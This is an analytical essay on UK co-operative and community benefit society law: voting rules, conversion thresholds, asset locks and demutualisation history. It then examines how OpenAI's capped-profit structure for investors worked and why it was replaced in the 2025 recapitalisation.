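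The Group had 7.38 million active members in May 2026, up from 6.2 million at the end of 2024, according to the Co-op Group's *Co-op Member-Owners Make Their Voices Heard as Part of Today's AGM* (2026). Participation in voting rose by more than 50 per cent in a year, much faster than membership. But the announcement doesn't give the number of votes, so the increase may be from a very low base.

Southern Co-op's merger shows how growth dilutes each member's vote. Before the merger, each member had one vote among about 300,000. In the enlarged Group, each has one among more than seven million, and Southern's former members make up only about 4 per cent of the membership.

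### Whether members can agree

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann offers an economic explanation of which businesses suit member control. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), he compares the costs of ownership for different groups, such as investors, workers, customers and suppliers. One of these is the cost of making decisions together, which is low when the owners want similar things and can be very high when they do not.

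Voting takes up members' time in meetings and in forming alliances, and it can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a food co-operative with 100 members votes on closing a village shop. Closure would save 60 members £10 each a year but cost the 40 who use the shop £50 each. If everyone votes in their own interest, closure wins by 60 to 40, although it saves members £600 in total and costs them £2,000. This happens because each member has one vote, however much they stand to gain or lose.

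Hansmann argues that investors have an advantage as owners because nearly all of them want the business to make more money. He also finds that successful member-owned businesses tend to have members in similar positions. Farm co-operatives often handle a single crop or a few closely related ones, and worker-owned firms are most common where the workers do much the same job, as partners in a law firm do.

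Conflicting interests among members could be a serious difficulty for a member-owned AI developer. Staff might want interesting research and secure jobs, customers might want cheap access to powerful models, and the wider public might want more caution. Members who agreed on safety in general could still disagree about whether a particular model was ready to release.

A society can reduce these problems by asking members to vote on fewer things, leaving technical decisions to a board with a clear purpose and letting members judge the board's record. The blocks of votes that Co-operatives UK defends can also stop a large group from repeatedly overruling a small one. These arrangements help, but they move the disagreement elsewhere, such as to the boardroom or to the negotiation over how many votes each group should have.

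Easy agreement is valuable only if the owners agree on the right aim. Investors may quickly agree to release a profitable but dangerous model. Hansmann's theory mainly explains which form of ownership has the lowest costs for a business and the people it deals with. It does not show that this form will protect everyone else. Member control does not guarantee that protection either, since customers who want a new model may be as impatient as investors.

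### Whether members can control managers

Equal voting also weakens each member's incentive to supervise the managers. A Group member who spends a weekend studying the accounts has one vote among more than seven million and almost no chance of changing the result. If better management saved her £5 a year, that would hardly justify the effort. In a company, a fund with 5 per cent of the shares has 5 per cent of the votes and receives 5 per cent of any gain, so it can afford to pay analysts.

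If a company's managers run it badly and its share price falls, an outsider can buy enough shares to take control and replace them. Nobody can do this to a society where each member has one vote, because buying more shares brings no more votes. The rule that keeps investors from taking control therefore also protects complacent managers.

Co-operatives UK warned the Law Commission that large consumer co-operatives have hundreds of thousands of members who are extremely unlikely to vote. If changing members' rights required the consent of 75 per cent of everyone affected, rather than 75 per cent of those who voted, these societies might never be able to do it.

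One remedy is to limit voting to active members, as some consumer co-operatives do by requiring a minimum level of purchases. This makes the electorate smaller but better informed. Another is a members' council, which can follow the business throughout the year, question directors and put motions to the annual meeting. The Group has such a council, but its proposals are advisory, so its influence depends largely on publicity and the board's goodwill.

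Defenders of co-operatives can also point out that most small shareholders in large companies do not vote either. This is only partly reassuring, because companies usually have some large shareholders with a strong reason to pay attention.

Hansmann himself gives a stronger reply, which is that ownership can protect people who rarely vote because it keeps control away from anyone with opposing interests. Members of an insurance mutual may know little about its management, but they know that no outside shareholders are pressing managers to raise premiums. Passive members of an AI developer could benefit similarly if no investor could dismiss its managers for delaying a release.

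That protection works only if the managers want to delay. They may prefer rapid growth because it brings them higher pay or prestige, or because they want to beat a rival. In a large society with low turnout, equal votes would stop investors from forcing a release but would do little to stop the managers from choosing one. Stopping them would require someone with access to the test results and the power to block a release.

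## What stops a society from removing its own limits

A society's members can change most of the rules that cap interest and equalise votes, and they can turn the society into a company. The more the society prospers, the more they stand to gain by doing so, because the caps stop anyone from taking out the wealth that builds up inside it.

### Why a successful cap tempts members to remove it

Ruth has no claim on the £5 million in her broadband society's reserves, because she gets back at most what she paid for her shares. But if the members converted the society into a company and divided the company's shares among themselves, some of that money would in effect become hers. The society would not have to sell anything first, because, as the Law Commission explains, a converted society remains the same legal body with the same property.

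If the members share the gain equally, the sum is simple:

windfall per member = (sale value − share capital at par) ÷ number of members

Suppose a co-operative has 100,000 members with £100 of shares each, or £10 million in total, and its sale value (what a buyer would pay for the business after allowing for its debts) is £210 million. If it were sold, each member would get her £100 back plus a windfall of £2,000, which is her share of the remaining £200 million. At 5 per cent interest, her shares earn £5 a year, so she would wait 400 years to receive £2,000 in interest.

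A society's members can share its reserves only by ending the society, and the less it has paid out over the years, the more there is to share. Shareholders in an ordinary company have no equivalent reason to change its form, because the price of their shares already reflects its reserves and they can sell when they like.

Members would also lose something, since the company's new owners would want a profit from them. Suppose higher prices cost each member £60 a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, £1,200 today would make up for losing £60 a year for ever, so a member who takes the £2,000 is still £800 better off. People who would have joined later also pay the higher prices, but they get no windfall and have no vote. The former members whose custom helped to build up the reserves get no windfall or vote either.

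The prospect of a windfall also attracts outsiders. If 50,000 people each buy a £1 share just before the vote, the payment to each member falls from £2,000 to £1,333, and each newcomer receives £1,333 for £1. In the 1990s the British press called people who did this "carpetbaggers".

### The votes needed to leave

Under the *Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies Act 2014*, a society needs two votes to become a company. At the first meeting, at least half of the eligible members must vote, and at least 75 per cent of those voting must be in favour. At a second meeting, between 14 days and a month later, a simple majority of those voting must confirm the decision, with no minimum turnout. The same thresholds apply if the society merges with a company or transfers its business to one.

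A merger with another society is much easier. It needs two thirds of the votes at the first meeting and a simple majority at the second, with no minimum turnout at either. For a society of 100,000 members, the main exits compare as follows:

| Exit | Threshold at the first or only vote | Fewest members who could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to a company | 75% of votes, with half the members voting | 37,500 |
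| Merger with, or transfer to, another society | Two thirds of votes | 3,334 at a 5% turnout |
| Dissolution by written agreement | Signatures from 75% of all members | 75,000 |
| Voluntary winding up | 75% of votes, as for a company | 3,750 at a 5% turnout |

Turnout is the main obstacle to conversion. Only about 5 per cent of Southern Co-op's members voted on its 2026 merger, whereas conversion to a company would have required at least half of them to vote. But members who ignore board elections may well vote when £2,000 depends on the result, so normal turnout is a poor guide to how safe a society is from conversion.

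The turnout rule also means that opponents with less than a quarter of the votes may do better by boycotting the meeting. Suppose 45,000 of the 100,000 members want to convert and 6,000 want to stop them. If all of them vote, turnout reaches 51,000 and the motion passes with 88 per cent support. If the 6,000 stay at home, turnout is only 45,000 and the motion fails.

Half the members means half of those entitled to vote under the society's rules. If the society in the example had limited voting to 20,000 active members, 7,500 votes could be enough to convert it. If the chair declares that the society took reasonable steps to count its eligible members and that the resolution passed, that declaration is conclusive. The FCA must then register the resolution, and the Act gives it no power to refuse on the ground that conversion is a bad idea.

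These safeguards protect large, scattered memberships better than small ones. An AI developer owned by 20 funds and founders could easily get half of them to a meeting, and 15 votes would always be enough to remove the limits.

Winding up looks like a weak point. Under the Act, societies wind up by the company procedure, which has no minimum turnout, and any surplus after debts goes to the members unless the rules direct otherwise. If a co-operative's rules don't cover the surplus, courts have tended to divide it in proportion to shareholdings, according to the Law Commission. A member with two thirds of the shares would then get two thirds of the reserves, despite having only one vote. The society has to close, but a liquidator could sell its business as a going concern.

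Many societies deal with this in their rules. Co-operatives UK's model rules for co-operatives with several kinds of member offer a choice between giving any surplus to another co-operative and sharing it among members, either equally or by a formula reflecting their contributions over the previous six years. Early respondents to the Law Commission's review disagreed about which should be the default. One wanted the surplus to follow members' trade over five years, while another thought members should never receive any of it. The Commission saw no obvious best answer and left the choice to each society.

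A merger does not release the reserves, because the new society is also under the Act. But it can move members into a society with looser rules, such as a higher cap on interest. The thresholds also do not cover every sale. The Co-operative Group lost control of its bank to investors in 2013 without changing its own legal form.

### Making the rules harder to change

A society can also loosen its limits while remaining a society. The Act requires it to have a procedure for changing its rules but lets it decide the details, so the vote needed to raise a 5 per cent cap on interest varies between societies.

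Some lawyers argue that the common law already forbids changes so fundamental that members could not have expected them when they joined. The Law Commission thinks relying on this argument would be risky. The Act lets societies change their rules, and expressly forbids only changes that increase a member's liability without that member's consent. The Act also lets members take the far more drastic step of converting to a company.

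Companies can entrench parts of their constitutions, making them harder to change than the rest, but societies have no express power to do so. Even if a society's rules required 90 per cent support for any change to its cap, the requirement could be of little use, because 75 per cent could convert the society into a company without the cap. A society's rules cannot currently raise the statutory threshold for conversion.

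The Law Commission has provisionally proposed to fix both problems. Each society would get a statutory power to entrench its rules and would choose how much support a change needed. Societies could also set stricter thresholds than the Act sets for conversion, merger and dissolution by written agreement. A society could, for example, require 80 per cent of the votes, with at least half the members voting.

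Members would have to reach the same thresholds to entrench a rule after registration as for conversion. Company law instead requires every member to agree, which the Commission thinks would be impossible for many societies.

Some people who spoke to the Commission liked the idea but worried that entrenchment could give one member a veto, contrary to co-operative democracy. Another worried that some societies might struggle to get enough members to vote. The Commission replied that equal votes are compatible with a high threshold, and that entrenched rules are supposed to be difficult to change. These answers are reasonable for a rule that still works well, but they help less if members entrench a mistake, such as an interest cap too low to attract the money the society later needs.

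### The asset lock

Community benefit societies can adopt a stronger protection, the statutory asset lock, which lets them use their assets only for the benefit of the community and a short list of permitted payments. Parliament provided for the lock in 2003, and the *Community Benefit Societies (Restriction on Use of Assets) Regulations 2006* set out its terms. A society can adopt it when it registers, or later by a vote that meets the conversion thresholds.

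Once a society has adopted the lock, its members cannot remove it, even unanimously. The society must copy the lock's wording from the Regulations into its rules, and the Regulations make that wording unalterable, so only a change in the law could release the assets.

The society can still pay its creditors, repay withdrawable shares and pay interest on them. It may transfer assets only to certain bodies:

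- another community benefit society with the same lock
- a community interest company
- a registered social landlord with an equivalent restriction
- a charity
- an equivalent body in Northern Ireland or abroad.

The lock also stops members from getting a windfall in the usual way, by converting the society into a company. Co-operatives UK's *Converting a society into a company* explains that a locked society can convert only if its remaining assets go to one of these bodies and the appropriate regulator consents. If the 100,000-member society had been a community benefit society with a lock, its members would not have received the £2,000, whatever majority voted to convert.

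Registered social landlords and charities cannot adopt the lock. This rule probably excludes many of the housing associations that hold most of societies' assets, although they face other restrictions. Charity law is stricter than the lock, because the lock lets assets pass to bodies that are not charities.

The Law Commission argues that every community benefit society already has an asset lock in practice, even if it hasn't adopted the statutory one, because it can stay registered only if it uses its assets for the community. Under FCA guidance, such a society cannot distribute its assets to members even when it dissolves or converts. The Commission therefore proposes to apply the statutory lock to all community benefit societies. The statutory lock would matter most after a conversion, when the new company leaves the register and the FCA loses its ordinary powers over it.

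The lock has gaps. The Regulations set no maximum rate of interest, so the limit on what investors earn has to come from elsewhere. A locked society may also transfer its assets to a community interest company, whose dividends can rise with its profits, although most of the value would stay locked in. The lock controls where the assets go but does little to control how quickly or carefully the society works. An AI developer could comply with it fully and still release a model too early if its directors believed the release would benefit the community.

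### How the registrar can enforce the lock

Suppose the treasurer of a locked village pub society sells its £150,000 building to a friend for £50,000. The FCA can order the society to put the breach right. If the treasurer knew what was going on, the FCA can make her pay the society a fair sum towards the £100,000 it lost and tell the society to remove her from office. If the FCA learns of the plan in time, it can ask a court to stop the sale.

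The *Community Benefit Societies (Restriction on Use of Assets) Regulations 2006* also protect the accused. The FCA must give a warning with reasons, allow a reasonable time for a reply and then issue a formal decision. The society or officer has 28 days to appeal, and the FCA's order does not take effect until the appeal is over. An officer who took all reasonable steps to prevent the breach does not have to pay and keeps her post.

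The FCA may use these powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in community benefit societies. The Law Commission thinks this test is too abstract and too hard to meet, since one dishonest society is unlikely to destroy public confidence in all the others. It points out that people still trade happily with companies, despite a long history of rogue ones. The Commission would let the FCA act whenever the FCA thinks it appropriate.

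Enforcement depends largely on the FCA, because the villagers who lose their pub would probably have no right to sue. Some people asked the Commission for a public guardian to protect the community's interest, as the Attorney General does for charities. The Commission thought the FCA's existing powers were enough.

### Why co-operatives have no lock

Co-operatives cannot use the statutory lock. The *Co-operatives, Mutuals and Friendly Societies Act 2023* lets the Treasury create one for them by regulation, covering all or some of an organisation's assets. Sir Mark Hendrick, the MP who sponsored the Act, told a committee that the aim was to keep assets for their original purpose, according to Parallel Parliament's *Co-operatives, Mutuals and Friendly Societies Bill (First sitting)*. The Treasury had made no regulations by September 2024 and appears to have made none since.

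Founders must therefore choose between the statutory lock, which requires registering as a community benefit society, and letting members benefit from trading with the society. Co-operatives UK (2025) told the Law Commission that this forces some founders into a second-best choice, and that the law should allow a society to serve both its members and the community.

The Law Commission wants to let co-operatives choose the same lock as community benefit societies. It also asked whether the Act should expressly allow a society's rules to create an "indivisible reserve", money that belongs to the society and that members can never share out. Recognising these reserves in the Act would make it easier for a government to tax them favourably, as Italy does. A society can already set up such a reserve, but it needs a lock or an entrenched rule to stop members from removing it later.

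### What the registrar does in practice

If the FCA cancels a society's registration, the society probably becomes an ordinary partnership or an unincorporated association, according to the Law Commission, so its members lose their limited liability. The society cannot return to the register, though its members can register a new one.

Cancellation is also badly suited to protecting a cap. If a co-operative starts paying its investors too much, the FCA can give notice of cancellation. After a month, it can direct the winding up of the society unless the society has taken steps to dissolve or convert to a company. This may not deter members who want to remove the limits, although they would still need enough votes to convert.

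Nearly all published cancellations are for paperwork failures. The FCA's *Cancellation of society registrations in 2023* lists 442 societies under the 2014 Act that lost their registration that year, all for failing to file annual returns and accounts. Its *Cancellation of society registrations during the financial year 2025-2026* lists 29 in the year to March 2026, for the same reason.

In April 2025, 1,170 co-operative and community benefit societies, about one in seven, were behind with their filings, according to the FCA's *Information on annual returns and accounts* (2025). One society lost its registration after filing nothing since 2012, and complained that it had first heard of the problem in March 2023, according to the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2024). If the registrar can take a decade to act on missing accounts, it may also be slow to notice when a society begins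 to favour its investors.

Late filing is also a criminal offence, with a fine of up to £1,000, but the FCA brought no prosecutions between 2020 and 2022. The FCA's *Mutual societies registration function 2024/25* describes a few other uses of its powers, including ordering a housing association to appoint a qualified auditor. Neither that update nor the one for 2025/26 mentions any action over an asset lock.

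The FCA says it sees "limited evidence of abuse" of societies, perhaps because most of them behave well. It does look for abuse, and has reviewed more than 3,200 society websites and over 400 sets of accounts. In 2025/26 it received 152 reports of concerns about 112 societies. But there is no published case of a breached lock or an excessive return to investors, so nobody can tell how firmly the FCA would act if a valuable society broke the rules.

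### How often societies convert

Few societies become companies. The FCA recorded 34 conversions in the five years to March 2025, and there were five more the following year. That is an average of between six and seven a year, from a register of more than 8,000. Over the same six years, 172 companies became societies.

These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about large windfalls because most societies are small and have little to share out. A society can also convert into a company limited by guarantee, which has no shares, according to the FCA's *RFCCBS 8.10 Conversion to a company*. Some of the 39 conversions may therefore have had nothing to do with money.

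Building societies give a better idea of what happens when the reserves are large. They are mutual lenders owned by their savers and borrowers, and they have their own legislation. A 1986 Act allowed them to become companies, and ten large ones gave up their mutual status between 1989 and 2000. The FCA counts eight of these between 1995 and 1999.

| Building society | End of mutual status | Later fate |
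|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | Floated, 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | Sold to Lloyds Bank, 1995 | Its branches and savings accounts passed in 2013 to TSB, which Lloyds floated in 2014 |
| National & Provincial | Sold to Abbey National, 1996 | Went to Santander with Abbey National |
| Alliance & Leicester | Floated, 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| Halifax | Floated, 1997 | Merged into HBOS in 2001, which Lloyds took over in a 2009 rescue |
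| Woolwich | Floated, 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Bristol & West | Sold to Bank of Ireland, 1997 | Its branches went to the Britannia Building Society in 2005 |
| Northern Rock | Floated, 1997 | The government nationalised it in 2008 after a run |
| Birmingham Midshires | Sold to Halifax, 1999 | Went to Lloyds with HBOS |
| Bradford & Bingley | Floated, 2000 | The government took it over in 2008 and sold its branches and savings business to Santander |

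Abbey National gave each qualifying member 100 free shares, worth £130 at the offer price. In 1997, Halifax members got at least 200 shares, worth nearly £1,500 when trading began, and Northern Rock members got 500, worth more than £2,000. Bradford & Bingley's board wanted to stay mutual, but in 1999 its members backed a proposal to convert, made by a plumber and fellow member named Stephen Major, and the board gave way.

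None of the ten survives as an independent company. This doesn't prove that conversion ruined them, though a link is plausible for Northern Rock. Building societies must raise at least half their funding from members' savings. As a bank, Northern Rock no longer faced that limit and paid for rapid growth mostly with money from the financial markets. In 2007 it could no longer raise enough there.

The link is weaker for the others. Banks that had never been building societies failed in the same crisis, and much of HBOS's loss came from lending to companies, a business that Bank of Scotland had brought to the merger. Staying mutual did not guarantee independence either, since 76 building societies merged into others between 1987 and 2024. Millions of people gave up mutual ownership when they were offered a large sum to do so, and the conversions are better evidence about that choice than about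 which form of ownership is safer.

### The 1997 bid and the defences that followed

The conversions made other mutuals look like targets. In early 1997 Andrew Regan, a young entrepreneur, prepared a bid of about £1.2 billion for the Co-operative Wholesale Society, the forerunner of the Co-operative Group. The society's leaders refused to negotiate and went to court over confidential documents that one of its executives had leaked to the bidders. The bid collapsed in April without a vote by the members, so it doesn't show whether they would have turned down the money.

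Parliament responded by making conversion harder. An Act of 2002, which began as a private member's bill, introduced the rule that half of a society's members must vote on becoming a company. The legislation for the asset lock followed a year later.

Nationwide, the largest building society, has defended itself against conversion since November 1997 by requiring new members to sign over any future windfall to charity. This removes the incentive to join for a windfall, even though the reserves are as large as before. Existing members kept their rights, and in 1998 they only narrowly rejected a proposal to convert. As they leave or die, fewer members have anything to gain from conversion. An AI developer could ask each new investor to make the same commitment, if investors would accept it.

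A high voting threshold blocked a more recent sale. Liverpool Victoria, an insurer, was a friendly society until 2020, when it became a company owned by its members. The following year its board asked members to approve a sale to Bain Capital, a private equity firm, and to drop a requirement that half of them take part in the vote. About 69 per cent of those voting supported the sale, short of the 75 per cent required. Most members stood to receive only £100, a small fraction of what Halifax had paid, and it is hard to say whether the sale would still have failed if they had been offered £2,000.

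## How OpenAI capped investors' returns, and why the cap was removed

OpenAI limited its investors' returns from March 2019 to October 2025. A society would have needed a vote of its members to end such a limit, but OpenAI negotiated the removal of its limit with its largest investor and two state attorneys general. It did so when it needed far more money than it had foreseen in 2019.

### The 2019 design

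OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it could accept donations but had no shares to sell. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up a partnership called OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit, and invited investors to become partners. OpenAI (2019) called the partnership a "capped-profit" company.

Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, which in the first round was 100 times the investment. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, as it made progress and the risk fell. Employees also held capped stakes, and any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

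An investor who put in $10 million, the example TechCrunch used at the time, could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If her stake would have earned her $1.5 billion without the cap, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. Greg Brockman, now its president, wrote in 2019 that "all but a fraction" of that value would go back to the world, according to journalist Garrison Lovely's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* in Obsolete. Sam Altman, the chief executive, thought a successful OpenAI might capture so much of the world's future wealth that no single group of investors should have it.

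OpenAI warned investors in their paperwork that its mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. But it also allowed for changes to the structure, saying "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

The early investors included Khosla Ventures, the charitable foundation of the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, and the University of Michigan, which invested $20 million. The Next Web reports that court documents give Michigan's stake a "target redemption value" of $2 billion. The figure is exactly 100 times the investment, so it is probably the ceiling under the old terms, although The Next Web treats it as the stake's current value.

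Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, after the first round. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told colleagues in an email that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining". GeekWire found the email among more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit. Hood expected Microsoft to make most of its money by selling computing power to OpenAI, which the cap did not limit.

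### When the cap would have started to bind

A cap changes nothing until an investor's stake is worth more than the maximum. Suppose that an investor's share of any payout equals her share of the company, and that she receives nothing until she sells. Then:

company value at which the cap binds = multiple × company value when she invested ÷ fraction of her original holding that she still has

If her $10 million buys 1 per cent of a company worth $1 billion, and the company issues no more shares, her stake reaches the $1 billion maximum when the company is worth $100 billion. In practice, a growing company keeps selling new shares, which dilutes the old ones. If her 1 per cent shrinks to 0.5 per cent, she reaches the cap when the company is worth $200 billion. If the company is worth $3 billion when she invests, the two figures become $300 billion and $600 billion.

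These starting values are assumptions, but the four cases show how quickly OpenAI's value approached a limit that had been remote. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it removed the cap in October 2025, and $852 billion by May 2026. In three of the four cases, the cap would have started to limit investors' returns before OpenAI removed it, and in the fourth, within the next seven months.

The calculation only approximates the real contracts, which entitled investors to sums of money rather than percentages of the company. Investors also receive nothing from a high valuation until the company distributes profits or they sell their stakes.

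### Lower multiples, then a rising cap

The multiples fell, and in 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post that collects public statements on the subject. The post suggests thinking of OpenAI as a company that negotiated a cap with each investor, because the well-known 100x cap applied only to the first round.

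In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. OpenAI did not comment publicly at the time, but a memo produced in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed the increase for Microsoft. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had sent the memo to the company's board in January 2023. According to GeekWire's report from the hearing, the memo projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the total investment of $13 billion, and gave the 20 per cent annual increase in a footnote.

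The $92 billion cap would have risen to about $110 billion after one 20 per cent increase, $191 billion after four and $570 billion after ten. If Microsoft's stake had started below the cap and grown by less than 20 per cent a year, it would never have reached the cap, so the increases left a real limit only on very fast growth.

It also came at the nonprofit's expense, because the nonprofit was paid last. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion before all its investors had received their maximum (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The nonprofit's own capped share of that total was $6.08 billion, or 100 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued the intellectual property it had contributed. It would get about 2 per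 cent of the first $275 billion and everything above that, but each annual increase raised the threshold.

### The money that depended on a new structure

By late 2024 OpenAI was raising money on the promise that it would restructure. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in two successive rounds could reportedly take back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would unwind the capped-profit arrangement. A further round led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025.

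OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control but that it would still remove the caps. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in The Information that OpenAI argued the revised plan satisfied its commitment to two large investors, SoftBank and Thrive Capital. The investors would evidently accept the nonprofit's control, at least on paper, once they had ordinary shares with no limit on their value.

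Altman explained the decision in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that is at least as capable as people in all areas), but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also said that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to serve its users and might eventually need trillions.

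The argument about competition is partly reasonable. A cap like this is meant to stop a few investors from owning an enormous share of the world's wealth, which is less likely if several companies split the market. Investors can also take their money to rivals that offer uncapped shares. But if competition kept OpenAI's profits modest, investors' returns would never reach the cap and they would have little reason to want it removed. Lovely makes this point in Obsolete and concludes that investors had begun to see a real chance of reaching their caps.

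OpenAI's need for money is well documented, but there is less evidence that the cap hindered its fundraising. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit governance structure, an objection that concerns control more than returns. The economist Luigi Zingales argued that a limit of 100 times the investment did not really constrain OpenAI's ability to raise funds. His argument is persuasive for the first round but less so for later investors, who faced much lower caps and could compare OpenAI's terms with those of companies that had no cap.

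In the negotiations, Microsoft could refuse to let OpenAI remove the cap, and it had no reason to agree unless the new terms were at least as good. Its 2019 investment made up 85 per cent of the partners' capital, and changes to OpenAI's structure needed the approval of partners who had contributed most of that capital. A Microsoft executive testified that this right of approval covered the 2025 change.

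### The recapitalisation of 28 October 2025

The main question was how to convert capped claims into percentage stakes in a company. The answer depended on what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued it at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. In September 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI provisionally agreed that Microsoft would get 32.5 per cent. At about the same time, OpenAI said the nonprofit would get shares worth at least $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025).

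The deal closed on 28 October. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which still appoints the company's directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings at closing:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value at closing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
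| Other investors, and current and former employees | 47% | $235 billion |

Microsoft's share had fallen from 32.5 per cent because OpenAI had sold new shares. Microsoft's stake was still worth more than the $92 billion in the 2023 memo, and more than the $110 billion that figure would have reached after one annual increase. Everyone now owns the same kind of stock, whose value rises with the company's and has no cap.

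The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to obtain more shares later. It will get these shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and it will get more of them the further the price exceeds that target. OpenAI has not said how many. According to a report in The Information, cited by Obsolete, the warrant could bring the Foundation shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company's value reached $5 trillion.

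The Foundation's holding has since grown in value but probably shrunk as a percentage. According to Luciano-Adams, OpenAI's representatives testified in May 2026 that it was worth nearly $200 billion. At a company value of $852 billion, a 26 per cent stake would have been worth about $222 billion, so new share sales appear to have diluted the holding to roughly 23 per cent. OpenAI's page still lists only the figures at closing.

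### Who gained the value above the cap

The Foundation gave up its claim to all returns above the caps in exchange for a fixed share of total returns. Whether that was a good bargain depends mostly on how much OpenAI eventually earns.

The table below compares the two arrangements, using Schizer's figures for the 2023 agreement. It assumes that OpenAI pays out the whole amount at once, that no investors joined after 2023, and that the Foundation keeps its full 26 per cent. The third column also assumes that every outside investor's cap had risen by 20 per cent four times.

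| Total paid to all holders | Nonprofit's share under the 2023 caps | The same after four annual increases | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | at most $6 billion | at most $6 billion | $26 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | at most $6 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $442 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4.4 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus anything from the warrant |

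The Foundation does better with its shares than it would have under the old caps if the total is below about $363 billion, or about $754 billion after the four increases. Above that, the old caps would have brought in more.

The real break-even point was higher, because investors who joined after 2023 would have had capped claims of their own. With a cap of five times, for example, every $10 billion of new investment adds $50 billion in claims that rank ahead of the nonprofit's and raises the break-even point by about $68 billion. These totals also aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, because buyers set that price for shares with no cap.

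Critics focus on the bottom rows of the table. Lovely calls the end of the caps "an enormous loss" for the nonprofit, which the warrant only slightly reduces. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI may have handed more of the public's entitlement to private interests than any other charity in history. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* dismisses one calculation that valued OpenAI at $30.9 trillion as "deeply silly", but argues that most of OpenAI's expected profit comes from the few possible futures in which profits exceed $1 trillion, which are the ones where the caps would have mattered.

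Mowshowitz also thinks that control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to between 20 and 40 per cent of the company, before counting any profits above the caps. This part of the case is weaker, because the Foundation did not sell its control and can still appoint and dismiss the directors. Critics doubt how much that power means when nearly the same people sit on both boards.

OpenAI's defence relies on the top rows of the table and on timing. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited many years for its share or never received it. The Foundation has begun by committing $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the court that the partnership had created one of the largest nonprofits in the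 world, but said he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026.

The two sides disagree about which row of the table is likely, so the table cannot settle the matter. If OpenAI had only a small chance of paying out trillions, a charity might sensibly prefer $130 billion in shares. But OpenAI had justified the cap in 2019 by saying that success would bring extraordinary sums, and it gave up the charity's claim to most of that money just as investors were starting to believe this.

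Schizer's testimony complicates the critics' account, because he thought the nonprofit had already done badly in 2023. Microsoft's maximum return was about 15 times the nonprofit's, and he questioned whether Microsoft's contribution was worth that much more. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, disputed that the terms were unfair to the nonprofit and said some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them, according to Local News Matters.

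The attorneys general were the officials best placed to judge the exchange. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She hired the financial advisers Moelis & Company and examined whether the nonprofit was being treated fairly in financial terms. She then issued a statement of no objection, announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The commitments she obtained cover safety, control and access to OpenAI's technology. None of them sets the size of the Foundation's stake or keeps any limit on investors' returns, and the announcement includes no estimate of the old claim's value.

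### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning the organisation into a business that enriched insiders and Microsoft. He claimed that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 had led OpenAI to abandon the cap, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. He asked for up to $134 billion, which he said should go to the OpenAI charity, and for the court to reverse past transactions where necessary.

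The trial in Oakland, California, brought out most of what is publicly known about the capped contracts, but the court did not decide whether removing the caps was fair. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

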